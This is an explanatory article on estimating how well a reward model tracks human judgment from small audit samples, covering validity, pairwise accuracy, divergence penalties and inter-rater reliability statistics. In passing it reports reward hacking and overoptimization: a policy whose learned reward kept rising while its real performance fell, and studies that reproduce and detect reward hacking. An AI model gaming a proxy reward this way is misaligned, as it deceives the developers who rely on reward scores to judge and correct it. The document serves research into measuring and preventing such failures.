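# Estimating how well a reward model tracks human judgment from small audit samples

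## Reward models, audits and the statistics the rest relies on

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score meant to predict how much people would approve of the response. Developers of AI systems build reward models because people cannot grade every response that a language model produces while it trains. Training or selection then pushes the system towards responses with high scores. How much this improves the system depends on how closely the scores follow human judgment. Developers can find that out only through an audit, in which they collect human judgments and compare them with the scores. Audits tend to be small and raters disagree, and both add error to the resulting estimate. Psychologists have worked on the same difficulties since 1904, when Charles Spearman showed how measurement errors lower a correlation. The methods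 they built to validate examinations and hiring tests apply to reward models with few changes.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Most reward models start out as language models. The developer adds a small output layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of a response into a single number, and then trains the whole on human preferences: a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects these choices to scores. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two responses to one prompt, then

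P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% probability that a person chooses A. The probability is 73% if A leads by 1 and 88% if A leads by 2. Training adjusts the model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a penalty, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives the actual choice. When A leads by 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature" in *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models from human feedback.

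The formula uses only the differences between scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, notes that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to one prompt therefore leaves every preference probability unchanged. As a result, the training data don't determine whether a score of 3 on a cooking question means the same as a score of 3 on a legal question, which complicates an audit that pools responses to many prompts.

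### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and divergence

The base policy is the AI model before any optimization, and the reward model scores its outputs. The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n, which draws n responses to a prompt from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the base policy.

Reinforcement learning changes it. The developer trains a new policy to earn high scores and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base policy, so that training maximizes

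average score − β × KL divergence from the base policy

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, in which the new policy multiplies the base policy's probability of each response by e^(score/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If one response outscores another by β, its odds against the other rise by a factor of about 2.7. Some researchers fix a limit on the divergence instead of a price for it, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) do in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*.

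KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence and chi-squared divergence both measure how far the optimized policy is from the base policy. The optimized policy gives a response y with probability π(y), and the base policy gives it with probability π₀(y). KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the optimized policy's responses. Chi-squared divergence is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over the same responses.

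The KL and chi-squared divergences treat rare outputs differently. If optimization raises a response's probability from 1 in 1,000 under the base policy to 1 in 10, that response adds 0.46 to the KL divergence and 9.9 to the chi-squared divergence. If the base probability were 1 in 100,000, it would add 0.92 and about 1,000. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends the chi-squared penalty because a KL penalty can stay small even when a policy drifts into text that the base policy would almost never write.

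For best-of-n, the distance depends mainly on n. Many papers give the KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper bound. For a model with two equally likely outputs, the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is close when every individual response is improbable, as with long texts. The chi-squared counterpart is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). At n = 4 the two formulas give 0.64 and 1.29, and at n = 64 they give 3.17 and 31.3.

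### Why human labels are few, and why the training data cannot replace them

Aouad and colleagues could train reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons because a larger reward model, with 70 billion parameters, supplied the preferences in place of people. Human judgment costs far more. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls dense human feedback throughout training infeasible. To check the automated judge that served as the paper's standard, two of its researchers graded responses from 24 randomly sampled evaluation steps. Gehrmann (2025) also points out in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that expert raters for long texts are notoriously hard to hire, and that existing reward models often judge better than non-experts do, so cheap labels may not be worth having.

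Developers already have many human labels in the comparisons used to train the reward model, but testing the model on them overstates its agreement with human judgment. Training fits the model's scores to those comparisons, including the raters' mistakes, so each mistake the model has memorized counts as agreement. According to Lambert, developers usually make only one pass over the preference data in training to limit this memorization.

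Setting some comparisons aside before training avoids testing the reward model on its own training data, but the responses in those comparisons may still differ from those the base policy normally gives. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes best-of-n sampling as a common way to construct the pairs. Pairs constructed this way are not a random sample from any population the developer wants to know about. Laidlaw and colleagues add that learned reward functions often fail outside the range of behaviour covered in training.

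Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure for comparisons, is also coarse. It is the share of pairs in which the response that people preferred has the higher score, so it ignores how far apart the scores are. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports experiments in which a growing share of the preference labels was swapped at random before training. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped for a small model and about 33% for a larger one, but accuracy did not change in step with the gap. With half the labels swapped, the data held no information about preferences, yet the scores still correlated with response length, at 0.39 compared with 0.16 for clean labels.

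An audit therefore needs fresh responses from the base policy, each with a reward-model score and at least one human rating that was not used in training. These responses form the audit sample. The human rating used as the standard is called the gold label, although a single rating is an imperfect measure of human judgment.

### Variance, correlation and the true score

The two researchers who graded by hand found that their scores differed from the automated judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they took as tight alignment. They may be right, but the average difference alone is not enough to show it. If all the human grades fell between 0.7 and 0.9, a judge that always returned 0.8 would do about as well, yet it couldn't tell a good response from a bad one. Optimization requires a score that rises and falls with human judgment, and measuring that takes two statistics.

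The variance of a set of numbers is the average squared distance from their mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Correlation measures how closely two quantities vary together. To calculate it for scores and ratings, we express each score and each rating as the number of standard deviations it lies above or below its own mean, multiply the two figures for each response, and average the products. The result lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend on the units, which suits reward models because their scores have no natural unit.

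If the correlation is 0.50, the best straight-line prediction for a response scoring one standard deviation above the mean is a rating half a standard deviation above the mean. On a seven-point scale with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, that is a predicted rating of 4.75, though individual ratings vary widely around the prediction. If scores and ratings both follow bell curves, the higher-scored of two random responses also gets the higher rating two times in three, compared with one in two by chance.

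Ratings need a model of their own, because two people often rate the same response differently. Classical test theory, the branch of psychology that grew from Spearman's work, treats each rating as a sum:

rating = true score + error

The true score of a response is the average rating it would get from the whole population of raters under the same instructions. The error is whatever makes one rating differ from that average: a misread sentence, a strict rater, a bad morning. By definition it averages zero. If three raters give a response 4, 5 and 6 and its true score is 5, their errors are −1, 0 and +1. The theory further assumes that errors have no correlation with true scores or with the errors of other raters. It follows that variances add up:

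variance of ratings = variance of true scores + variance of errors

"True" is a technical term here. If the whole population of raters likes long answers or overlooks the same false claim, the true score includes that preference or oversight, and averaging over more raters will not remove it. The true score also depends on who the raters are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about training data: pooling many people's comparisons yields one score shaped by how the developer sampled and combined them, and there is no underlying neutral "human preference". An audit can therefore show only how well a reward model predicts the average verdict of a certain group of people under certain instructions.

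### The parallel with hiring

Auditing a reward model is like checking whether job applicants who score high on an employer's test do better work. The test score corresponds to the reward-model score, a supervisor's rating of job performance to the human label, and hiring to selecting outputs. Best-of-n corresponds to hiring the top scorer from n applicants. In AI research, Aouad and colleagues arrive at nearly the same comparison. Their results suggest that optimizing against a reward model resembles choosing among independent random draws with noisy information about which is best.

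Supervisors' ratings are a flawed measure of job performance. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* describes them as the most widely used performance measure in work psychology and traces researchers' distrust of them mainly to how well different raters' scores correlate. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* lists influences on ratings that have little to do with the work, such as an employee's height and facial attractiveness. Some studies also use other measures, such as the production records and work-sample tests included in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*. Similarly, AI developers can use a program to check answers to mathematics problems, which makes a reward model matter less there, but for most open-ended writing they have only human ratings.

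The parallel with hiring fits best-of-n better than reinforcement learning. An employer picks from the people who applied, just as best-of-n picks from outputs the model has already produced. Reinforcement learning changes what the model produces, which is most like coaching applicants for the test. After coaching, a high score may no longer mean what it did before.

### The running example

A developer draws 200 responses at random from the base policy, and one rater grades each response. For a random 60 of these, a second rater from the same population also grades the response without seeing the first rating. The correlation between reward-model score and rating is 0.50 across the 200 responses, and the correlation between first and second rating is also 0.50 across the 60.

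For now, the example assumes that average response quality and the reward model's average score are the same for every prompt. In practice, some prompts are easy and most responses to them are good. A correlation pooled across prompts then mixes the reward model's ability to tell easy prompts from hard ones with its ability to tell good responses from bad ones to the same prompt, and best-of-n uses only the second ability.

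The score–rating figure is realistic. Gehrmann asked several language models whether summaries were faithful to their source articles and compared the answers with human judgments on 7,793 summaries. The correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.50. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), ratings of the 25 models' behaviour by people and by AI judges correlated at 0.51 on average. But each human figure in that study averaged dozens of ratings, which removes much of the noise in a single rating.

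The reward model in the example tracks human judgment only moderately, but the raters track each other no better, so part of the mismatch may come from noise in their ratings. The developer needs to know how much, yet researchers often don't report this. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), on software that estimates how safe streets look to pedestrians, found that work in its field generally reports agreement with human judgments but rarely the reliability of those judgments.

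The estimate can also be too high, because raters and the reward model may both favour long or confident answers, and a shared bias looks like accuracy. In Gehrmann's test, two of the AI judges agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries, against 73% agreement among human raters, which Gehrmann attributes to the judges' reliance on similar features of the text. The estimate also depends on which responses are rated. The example uses a random draw, but a developer may have ratings only for responses that already won a best-of-n selection, and the correlation among those may differ from the correlation among all responses. Both figures are also subject to chance, since another 200 responses would have given a different correlation, and the agreement between raters rests on just 60 pairs. More ratings cost money, so a developer has to decide whether the next hundred should go to new responses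 or to second opinions on those already rated.

The developer then has to decide how hard to optimize. Experiments have shown that optimizing too hard against a reward model eventually makes the outputs worse, and the audit describes only what the base policy already does. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) note in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that a correlation measured on the base policy's ordinary outputs does not constrain the true value of outputs it never produces. The audit covers rare outputs only slightly better. The winner of a best-of-64 selection scores, on average, higher than about 98.5% of the base policy's outputs, and a random sample of 200 contains about three responses from the top 1.5%.

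## Criterion validity: what the correlation with human judgment measures

In psychology, a criterion is the outside measure that a test should predict, and criterion validity is the test's correlation with that measure. For a reward model, the criterion is human judgment of the outputs. Observed validity (r) is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the ratings people gave. True validity (ρ) is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the true scores. In the running example, r is 0.50 and ρ is unknown, because error in the ratings normally makes r lower than ρ.

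Both figures need a stated distribution of outputs (how often each prompt and each kind of response comes up), because changing the distribution changes the correlation for the same reward model. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), the language model GPT-5 graded four answers of similar quality to each of 5,000 prompts. Its grades correlated at 0.47 with reference scores that came with the dataset. Adding deliberately unhelpful answers raised the correlation to 0.82 because GPT-5 could spot the bad answers, although it judged the original ones no better than before.

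The choice of raters also matters. Gehrmann argues that a reward model used in training has to reflect one organisation's policies, such as which requests a model should refuse, so its scores transfer poorly to other organisations. A general benchmark may therefore be of little use to a developer. For example, *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports training with 17 reward models in several languages. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in how well the trained policies did, while accuracy on a benchmark about culture explained more than 60%.

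A validity of 0.50 therefore describes how well a reward model's scores correlate with the judgments of a particular population of raters on a particular distribution of outputs. The figure is incomplete unless the raters and outputs are specified too.

### Construct validity, agreement and calibration

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure, rather than something that tends to accompany it. A high correlation with human judgment is some evidence of construct validity but doesn't establish it. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a person who froze during a presentation and turns to a chatbot. One reply is sympathetic and the other is clinical. A reward model correctly picks the sympathetic reply, but its written reason is that the reply uses bullet points. This choice counts as a success for criterion validity,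 but optimizing against the reward model could produce replies with far too many bullet points.

Lai and colleagues compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing. Their accuracies were within one percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. On one benchmark, a third model judged the reasons behind their correct choices unsound 59% of the time for RRM-32B and 40% of the time for Qwen3-14B. The researchers then used each reward model to train a copy of the same policy. The copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on a broad set of tasks, while the copy trained with RRM-32B got much worse, even as its reward kept rising. Two reward models are too few to prove that the unsound reasons caused this difference, but nearly equal accuracy clearly did not mean the models were equally safe to optimize.

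Agreement is a stricter standard than correlation because it requires the scores to be close to the human ratings. It has no direct meaning for most reward models, whose scores have no natural unit, but it matters for language models that grade on a fixed scale.

A reward model is calibrated if the probabilities its scores imply match how often people prefer each response. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score lead of 1 implies a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, so a calibrated model's higher-scoring response is preferred in 73% of such pairs. Multiplying every score by three would not change the rankings or the correlation with human ratings, but the formula would then give 95% for these pairs, even though people still prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that the well-calibrated reward models on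 a public benchmark also tended to be accurate, though the match was imperfect.

### What a correlation leaves out: level and scale

A correlation doesn't depend on the scores' average or spread, so adding 100 points to every score, or doubling every score, doesn't change it. An audit of essay graders shows how large the differences in average or spread that a correlation misses can be.

In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve language models each graded 977 Portuguese essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1000. The essays were practice for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and human graders on public essay-correction websites had already scored them. Sunkavalli measured each model's severity as the average gap between its scores and the human ones. The most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 30 points above the humans on average, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6,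 scored 189 points below them. Despite this 219-point range, all twelve correlations with the human scores lay between 0.47 and 0.56, with 0.50 for the most lenient model and 0.53 for the harshest.

Trained people differ far less in severity than the models do. On a second set of essays, written in English, two human raters differed on average by about 1% of the scale, while the models' severity spanned 15% to 33% of it, depending on the essay task.

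Severity like this matters wherever a fixed threshold applies. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays were passed by the human graders but failed by Nova Lite, one of the harsher models. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-scored essays to estimate the model's average offset and subtracted it from the model's scores. These wrongful fails dropped to 10% of all essays, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%. The adjustment corrected the model's average severity but could not correct its disagreement with people about which essays were better, which a correlation of about 0.5 reflects.

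For a reward model, the overall level of its scores usually doesn't matter. Best-of-n selects the same response if every score rises by 100. In reinforcement learning, the added constant multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The level does matter when a developer uses a fixed cutoff, such as withholding any response that scores below 2, or compares scores from two versions of a model. In Sunkavalli's audit, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score of the same essays by 133 points.

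Doubling every score leaves validity and the best-of-n winner unchanged, but it changes the policy that reinforcement learning produces. The optimal policy weights each response by e^(score/β), where β sets the penalty for moving away from the base policy, so doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models with the same validity can therefore move a policy very different distances under the same training settings.

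### Pooled and within-prompt validity

A correlation pooled across prompts reflects both how well the reward model tells easy prompts from hard ones and how well it tells good responses to the same prompt from bad ones. The two abilities combine as follows:

r(pooled) = √(b₁b₂) × r(between) + √((1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)) × r(within)

Here b₁ is the share of score variance that lies between prompts, and b₂ is the same share for ratings. The between-prompt correlation compares the prompts' average scores with their average ratings. The within-prompt correlation compares how far each response's score and rating lie from the averages for its prompt.

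Suppose half the variance in both reward model scores and human ratings lies between prompts, and the two correlate at 0.9 between prompts and 0.3 within them. The pooled correlation is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. But best-of-n chooses among responses to one prompt, so the validity that matters for selection is the within-prompt correlation of 0.3.

Landesberg's data have this structure in a more extreme form. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's grades and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The pooled correlation was 0.47 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.27. By the formula, the within-prompt part contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47. When Landesberg used the grades to pick one of the four answers to each prompt, the picks achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picks would have achieved. GPT-5's top choice was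 the best answer 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

Some of that shortfall comes from ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct grades, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare the answers directly. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement rose from 21% to 61%. Most reward models give finely graded scores that would seldom tie, so 21% is probably too low for them. The gap between the two correlations is harder to dismiss, because it appeared for all five language models that Landesberg tested on a smaller set of prompts. The correlations ranged from 0.87 pooled and 0.70 within prompts for the best model to 0.31 and 0.23 for the worst.

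The effect of pooling depends on the material. In Sunkavalli's audit, the essay question accounted for only 3.5% of the variance in scores, so the pooled correlation would be close to the within-question one. Pooling can also make a reward model look worse than it is. Training on comparisons leaves the average score for each prompt undetermined, so those averages may have little relation to response quality. If the correlation is 0.6 within prompts and zero between them, and half the variance is again between prompts, the pooled correlation is 0.3. A developer might then reject a reward model that would have worked well for best-of-n.

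To measure within-prompt validity, an auditor subtracts each prompt's average score and average rating before calculating the correlation. This requires at least two rated responses to the same prompt, so an audit of 200 responses to 200 different prompts cannot separate the two abilities. The running example assumes that its correlation of 0.50 is also the within-prompt correlation.

### From correlation to pairwise accuracy

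Most published evaluations of reward models report accuracy on pairs of responses instead of a correlation. If scores and ratings jointly follow a normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve, one can be converted into the other:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The formula works for r in the same way, and then gives the accuracy against actual ratings instead of true scores.

The reward model ranks two random responses correctly if the difference in their scores has the same sign as the difference in their ratings. With each difference measured in its own standard deviations, the two behave like the positions of a randomly spun needle's tip along two axes that meet at an angle θ, whose cosine is the correlation. The signs disagree when the needle stops in one of two opposite wedges, each of angle θ. Since a full turn is 2π, this happens with probability 2θ/2π, or θ/π. Subtracting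 this from one and rewriting θ in terms of the correlation gives the formula.

| Correlation | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.707 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 50% | 59.7% | 66.7% | 70.5% | 75% | 85.6% |

A reward model with a moderate correlation thus ranks pairs modestly better than chance. In the worked case above, the pooled correlation of 0.6 suggests that the reward model would rank about 70% of pairs correctly, but the figure is just under 60% for two responses to the same prompt.

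The formula can also convert accuracy into correlation. The two reward models that Lai and colleagues compared both scored about 65% on a benchmark of human preferences, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes that both responses in a pair are random draws. Many benchmarks instead pair a good response with a deliberately flawed one, and a reward model can score very high on such pairs even if it often misranks two ordinary responses.

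Gehrmann's test on summaries used "accuracy" in a second sense, the share of the language models' yes-or-no answers that matched the human ones, and the formula for pairs does not apply to it. The correlations of 0.42 to 0.50 came with accuracies of 70% to 74%, while the formula would give 64% to 67%.

### Whether accuracy predicts the quality of the optimized policy

Developers care about validity because they expect a more valid reward model to produce a better policy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this expectation using accuracy as the measure of validity. The true human reward isn't available for every response, so they used reward models as both the gold standard and its imperfect stand-ins. They trained ten reward models from the same starting model, each with a different share of its training labels flipped at random. Each served in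 turn as the gold standard for the other nine, giving 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured the stand-in's accuracy on a standard benchmark and optimized a policy against the stand-in. They then measured the policy's gain on the gold standard as a fraction of the gain from optimizing the gold standard directly.

More accurate stand-in reward models generally gave better policies. The rank correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. But stand-ins with similar accuracy could lead to different outcomes, especially under PPO. Wen and colleagues think best-of-n outcomes are easier to predict because the method is more local and stable.

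They also tried other measures of a stand-in's quality. With five responses per prompt, the ordinary correlation between its scores and the gold scores predicted outcomes slightly better than accuracy on single pairs did (0.66 against 0.64 for best-of-n, and 0.69 against 0.64 under PPO), but these gaps are about as large as the reported uncertainty. A standard measure of calibration error predicted almost nothing, at 0.17 and 0.06. The choice of prompts made a larger difference. For best-of-n on mathematics questions, accuracy on mathematics prompts predicted the outcome at 0.61, compared with only 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of prompt.

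The experiment's main weakness is that its gold standard was itself a model, and one closely related to the models under test. Errors from flipped labels may also be more regular than those of reward models trained by different developers on different data. Later studies used more varied reward models and got mixed results.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable result in *RewardBench 2*. They used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. Average benchmark score and average task performance correlated at 0.87. They also trained policies with PPO using 17 reward models, and there the benchmark did little more than identify the poor ones. Reward models that scored anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies, except when the reward model and the policy were built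 on different starting models. In that case, even a top-scoring reward model often failed to improve the policy at all. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model.

The design of the benchmark explains some of the disagreement between studies. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 designs for a mathematics benchmark, using 14 reward models. It tested how well each design predicted overoptimization, measured by how far a reward model's scores and the share of correct answers diverged as best-of-n selection became stronger. A design that paired correct solutions written by people with incorrect ones from a language model explained 1% to 3% of the differences in overoptimization between reward models.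 Its correct solutions averaged 219 tokens (word fragments), about half as long as machine-written ones, so a reward model could identify them by length alone. Another design, with three correct and three incorrect solutions from a variety of models, explained 84% to 94%.

Benchmarks are much worse at predicting how reward models will perform in use when preferences differ from person to person. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) measures whether reward models follow individual users' preferences. Its rankings of reward models correlated at only 0.26 with their rankings in best-of-n and 0.37 with their rankings under PPO, and two older benchmarks had lower correlations.

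Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, also found that a reward model's accuracy only weakly predicts the gain from reinforcement learning. They trained four policies with 13 reward models each and compared accuracy with the resulting gain, again using a separate reward model as the gold standard. The rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Their explanation is that accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair the same, but in reinforcement learning a response generally becomes more likely only if it scores above the policy's current average. Confusing two bad responses that both score below the average therefore does almost no harm. A mediocre response that the policy already gives often can do more damage, because training may settle on it and take very long to reach a better one, so scoring it too low can even speed training up. When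 Shang and colleagues stopped counting mistakes on responses below the average, accuracy usually became a better predictor, though still a weak one.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that if a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, reinforcement learning gets little signal and progresses slowly, even when the model ranks the outputs perfectly. An audit that reports only a correlation would miss this problem, because calculating a correlation divides out the spread of the scores.

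## Inter-rater reliability: how much of a rating is noise

In the running example, the reward model's scores correlate at 0.50 with single human ratings, and some of the shortfall from 1 comes from the raters. Reliability (rel) measures how much of a rating is signal. It is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from true scores:

rel = variance of true scores / variance of ratings

Reliability would be 1 if every rater gave each response its true score, and 0 if raters picked numbers at random.

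Two independent ratings of the same responses are enough to estimate reliability, the variance of true scores divided by the variance of ratings, even though true scores cannot be observed. Because rating errors are unrelated to true scores and to each other, the two ratings have only the true score in common. Their covariance (the average product of their differences from their means) therefore equals the variance of the true scores. The correlation is this covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Two raters from the same population produce ratings with the same standard deviation, so that product is the variance of the ratings. The correlation between the raters therefore equals the reliability.

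The 60 double-rated responses in the running example gave a correlation of 0.50, so about half the variance in a single rating is error. On a seven-point scale where ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the errors have a standard deviation of 1.06, so one person's rating is typically about a point from the true score. The derivation fails if the second rater sees the first rating, because the second rating then repeats some of the first one's error and the correlation comes out too high.

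Reliability also depends on how much the responses vary in quality. If the developer moves to a base policy whose responses have half the variance in true scores, and the raters err as much as before, the reliability of a single rating falls from 0.50 to 0.33. Something like this may have happened in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), for which seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories by recent language models. The reliability of one reader's judgment averaged 0.08 across five qualities such as empathy and engagement. An earlier study of the same qualities had reached 0.24 with stories that differed more in quality, a mix of human stories from Reddit and stories by older, often weaker models. But the earlier readers rated stories while the later ones chose between them, so the narrower range of quality may not explain the whole drop.

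### Coefficients of agreement

Researchers report agreement between raters using several measures that are not interchangeable. Suppose one rater gives four responses 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale, and another gives them 4, 5, 6 and 7. The two raters rank the responses identically, but the second scores each one two points higher.

| Coefficient | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
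| Percentage agreement | Share of responses with identical ratings | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | Identical ratings beyond those expected by chance | −0.14 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Size of the disagreements compared with chance | 0.22 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | Share of variance that lies between responses, with leniency counted as error | 0.45 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | The same share with leniency left out | 1.00 |

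Percentage agreement makes no allowance for luck. Two people who toss coins to choose between two options agree half the time.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa treats labels as unordered categories, so a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts as much as one between 1 and 7. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two raters.

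Kappa can be close to zero even when raters almost always agree. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should use remembered preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test situations and another accepted 199. Their 99.5% agreement is exactly the agreement expected by chance from those totals, so kappa is 0. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of annotations, but kappa was only 0.067 because nearly every annotation was correct. A variant of kappa that fixes chance agreement at 50% gave 0.853. The low kappa means that the experts' labels hardly vary, not that the experts were careless. A reward model's scores cannot correlate well with such labels.

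Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement, for example by the squared difference between two ratings. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It assumes that raters are interchangeable, so a rater who is more generous than the others lowers alpha.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is itself a ratio of variances. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the absolute-agreement form as the fraction of variance that comes from genuine differences between items. The consistency form first removes each rater's average. For k raters who all grade the same responses, it is

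ICC = (M₁ − M₂) / (M₁ + (k − 1) × M₂)

where M₁ is k times the variance of the responses' average ratings, and M₂ is the variance left over after subtracting the effects of response and rater. With two raters whose ratings are equally spread out, this equals the correlation between them.

The choice of coefficient matters because correcting a validity estimate for rater noise involves dividing by the square root of the reliability, which makes sense only if the reliability is a share of variance. In the example with four responses, the reward model would have the same correlation with either rater's ratings, so 1.00 is the right figure for an audit with a single rater. If the two raters split a large set of responses at random, a response's rating would depend partly on who graded it, and 0.45 would be more suitable. Percentage agreement is wrong in both cases. Alpha approximates the ICC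 only when raters differ little in leniency.

In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three Bangla speakers rated how well eight language models summarized the emotion of 290 sentences in emojis. Correlations between pairs of raters were about 0.17. The absolute-agreement ICC and alpha were lower, at 0.116 and 0.014, largely because the raters' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31 on a five-point scale.

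When two raters choose between two labels, and each uses a given label as often as the other does, kappa equals the correlation between their labels. It is then a valid reliability for those labels, but not for the same people's ratings on a finer scale. Suppose the raters in the running example judged only whether each response belongs in the better half. If their underlying ratings follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.50, they would agree 67% of the time and kappa would be 0.33. If they instead judged whether each response belongs in the top tenth, agreement would rise to 86% and kappa would fall to 0.25. A developer who entered 0.86 as the reliability of these top-tenth labels would treat them as nearly free of error, although three quarters of their variance is noise.

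### Averaging several raters

A developer can reduce noise by averaging several ratings of each response. To see by how much, set the variance of a single rating to 1, so that true scores contribute rel and errors contribute 1 − rel. Averaging k ratings leaves the true score as it was. The errors are independent and partly cancel, so the variance of their average is (1 − rel)/k. The reliability of the average is therefore

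rel_k = rel / (rel + (1 − rel)/k) = k·rel / (1 + (k − 1)·rel)

Charles Spearman and William Brown published this formula separately in 1910. Under the formula, reliability in the running example would rise from 0.50 with one rater to 0.67 with two, 0.80 with four, and 0.90 with nine. In the short-story study, where the average reliability of a single reader was 0.08, reaching 0.80 would take 46 readers.

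### Leniency, taste and changes of mind

Classical test theory puts all differences between a rating and the true score into a single error term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in a 1972 book, splits that term by source. Sunkavalli summarizes the theory as dividing the variance among raters, tasks and occasions, then projecting how reliable other designs would be. For ratings of model outputs, the main sources of error are differences in raters' leniency, disagreement between raters over particular responses, and raters changing their minds over time.

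Raters differ a good deal in leniency even when they have the same instructions. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. A rater's leniency doesn't lower a correlation if that rater grades every response, but it adds noise if several raters split the responses. Asking raters to compare two responses removes most of the problem, because a lenient rater is lenient toward both.

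The running example accounts for differences in leniency correctly as long as the developer assigns second raters in the same way as first raters. If many people divide the work in both sets of ratings, these differences lower the correlation between raters just as they lower the correlation with the reward model. But if one person grades all 200 responses and a changing group supplies the 60 second ratings, the differences lower only the correlation between raters, and the reliability estimate is too low.

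Disagreement over particular responses often reflects taste. One of the seven readers in the short-story study preferred the story from the model trained to reason in 80% of pairs, while another did so in 37%. Most readers' overall choices closely followed their own judgments on at least one of the five qualities, which would not happen if they had answered at random. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* concludes that the readers weighed these qualities differently and were not careless. These differences in taste still count as error for a reward model meant to predict a population's average verdict, though not for one built to serve a single reader. Averaging over more raters reduces this error.

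People also disagree with their own earlier ratings. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose between two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 of these choices in total, without seeing their earlier picks. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% when their first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight. With only 75 repeats, the overall figure could easily be ten points off. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two public preference datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, and found that the typical annotator, not just a few unreliable ones, routinely gave inconsistent answers to similar prompts.

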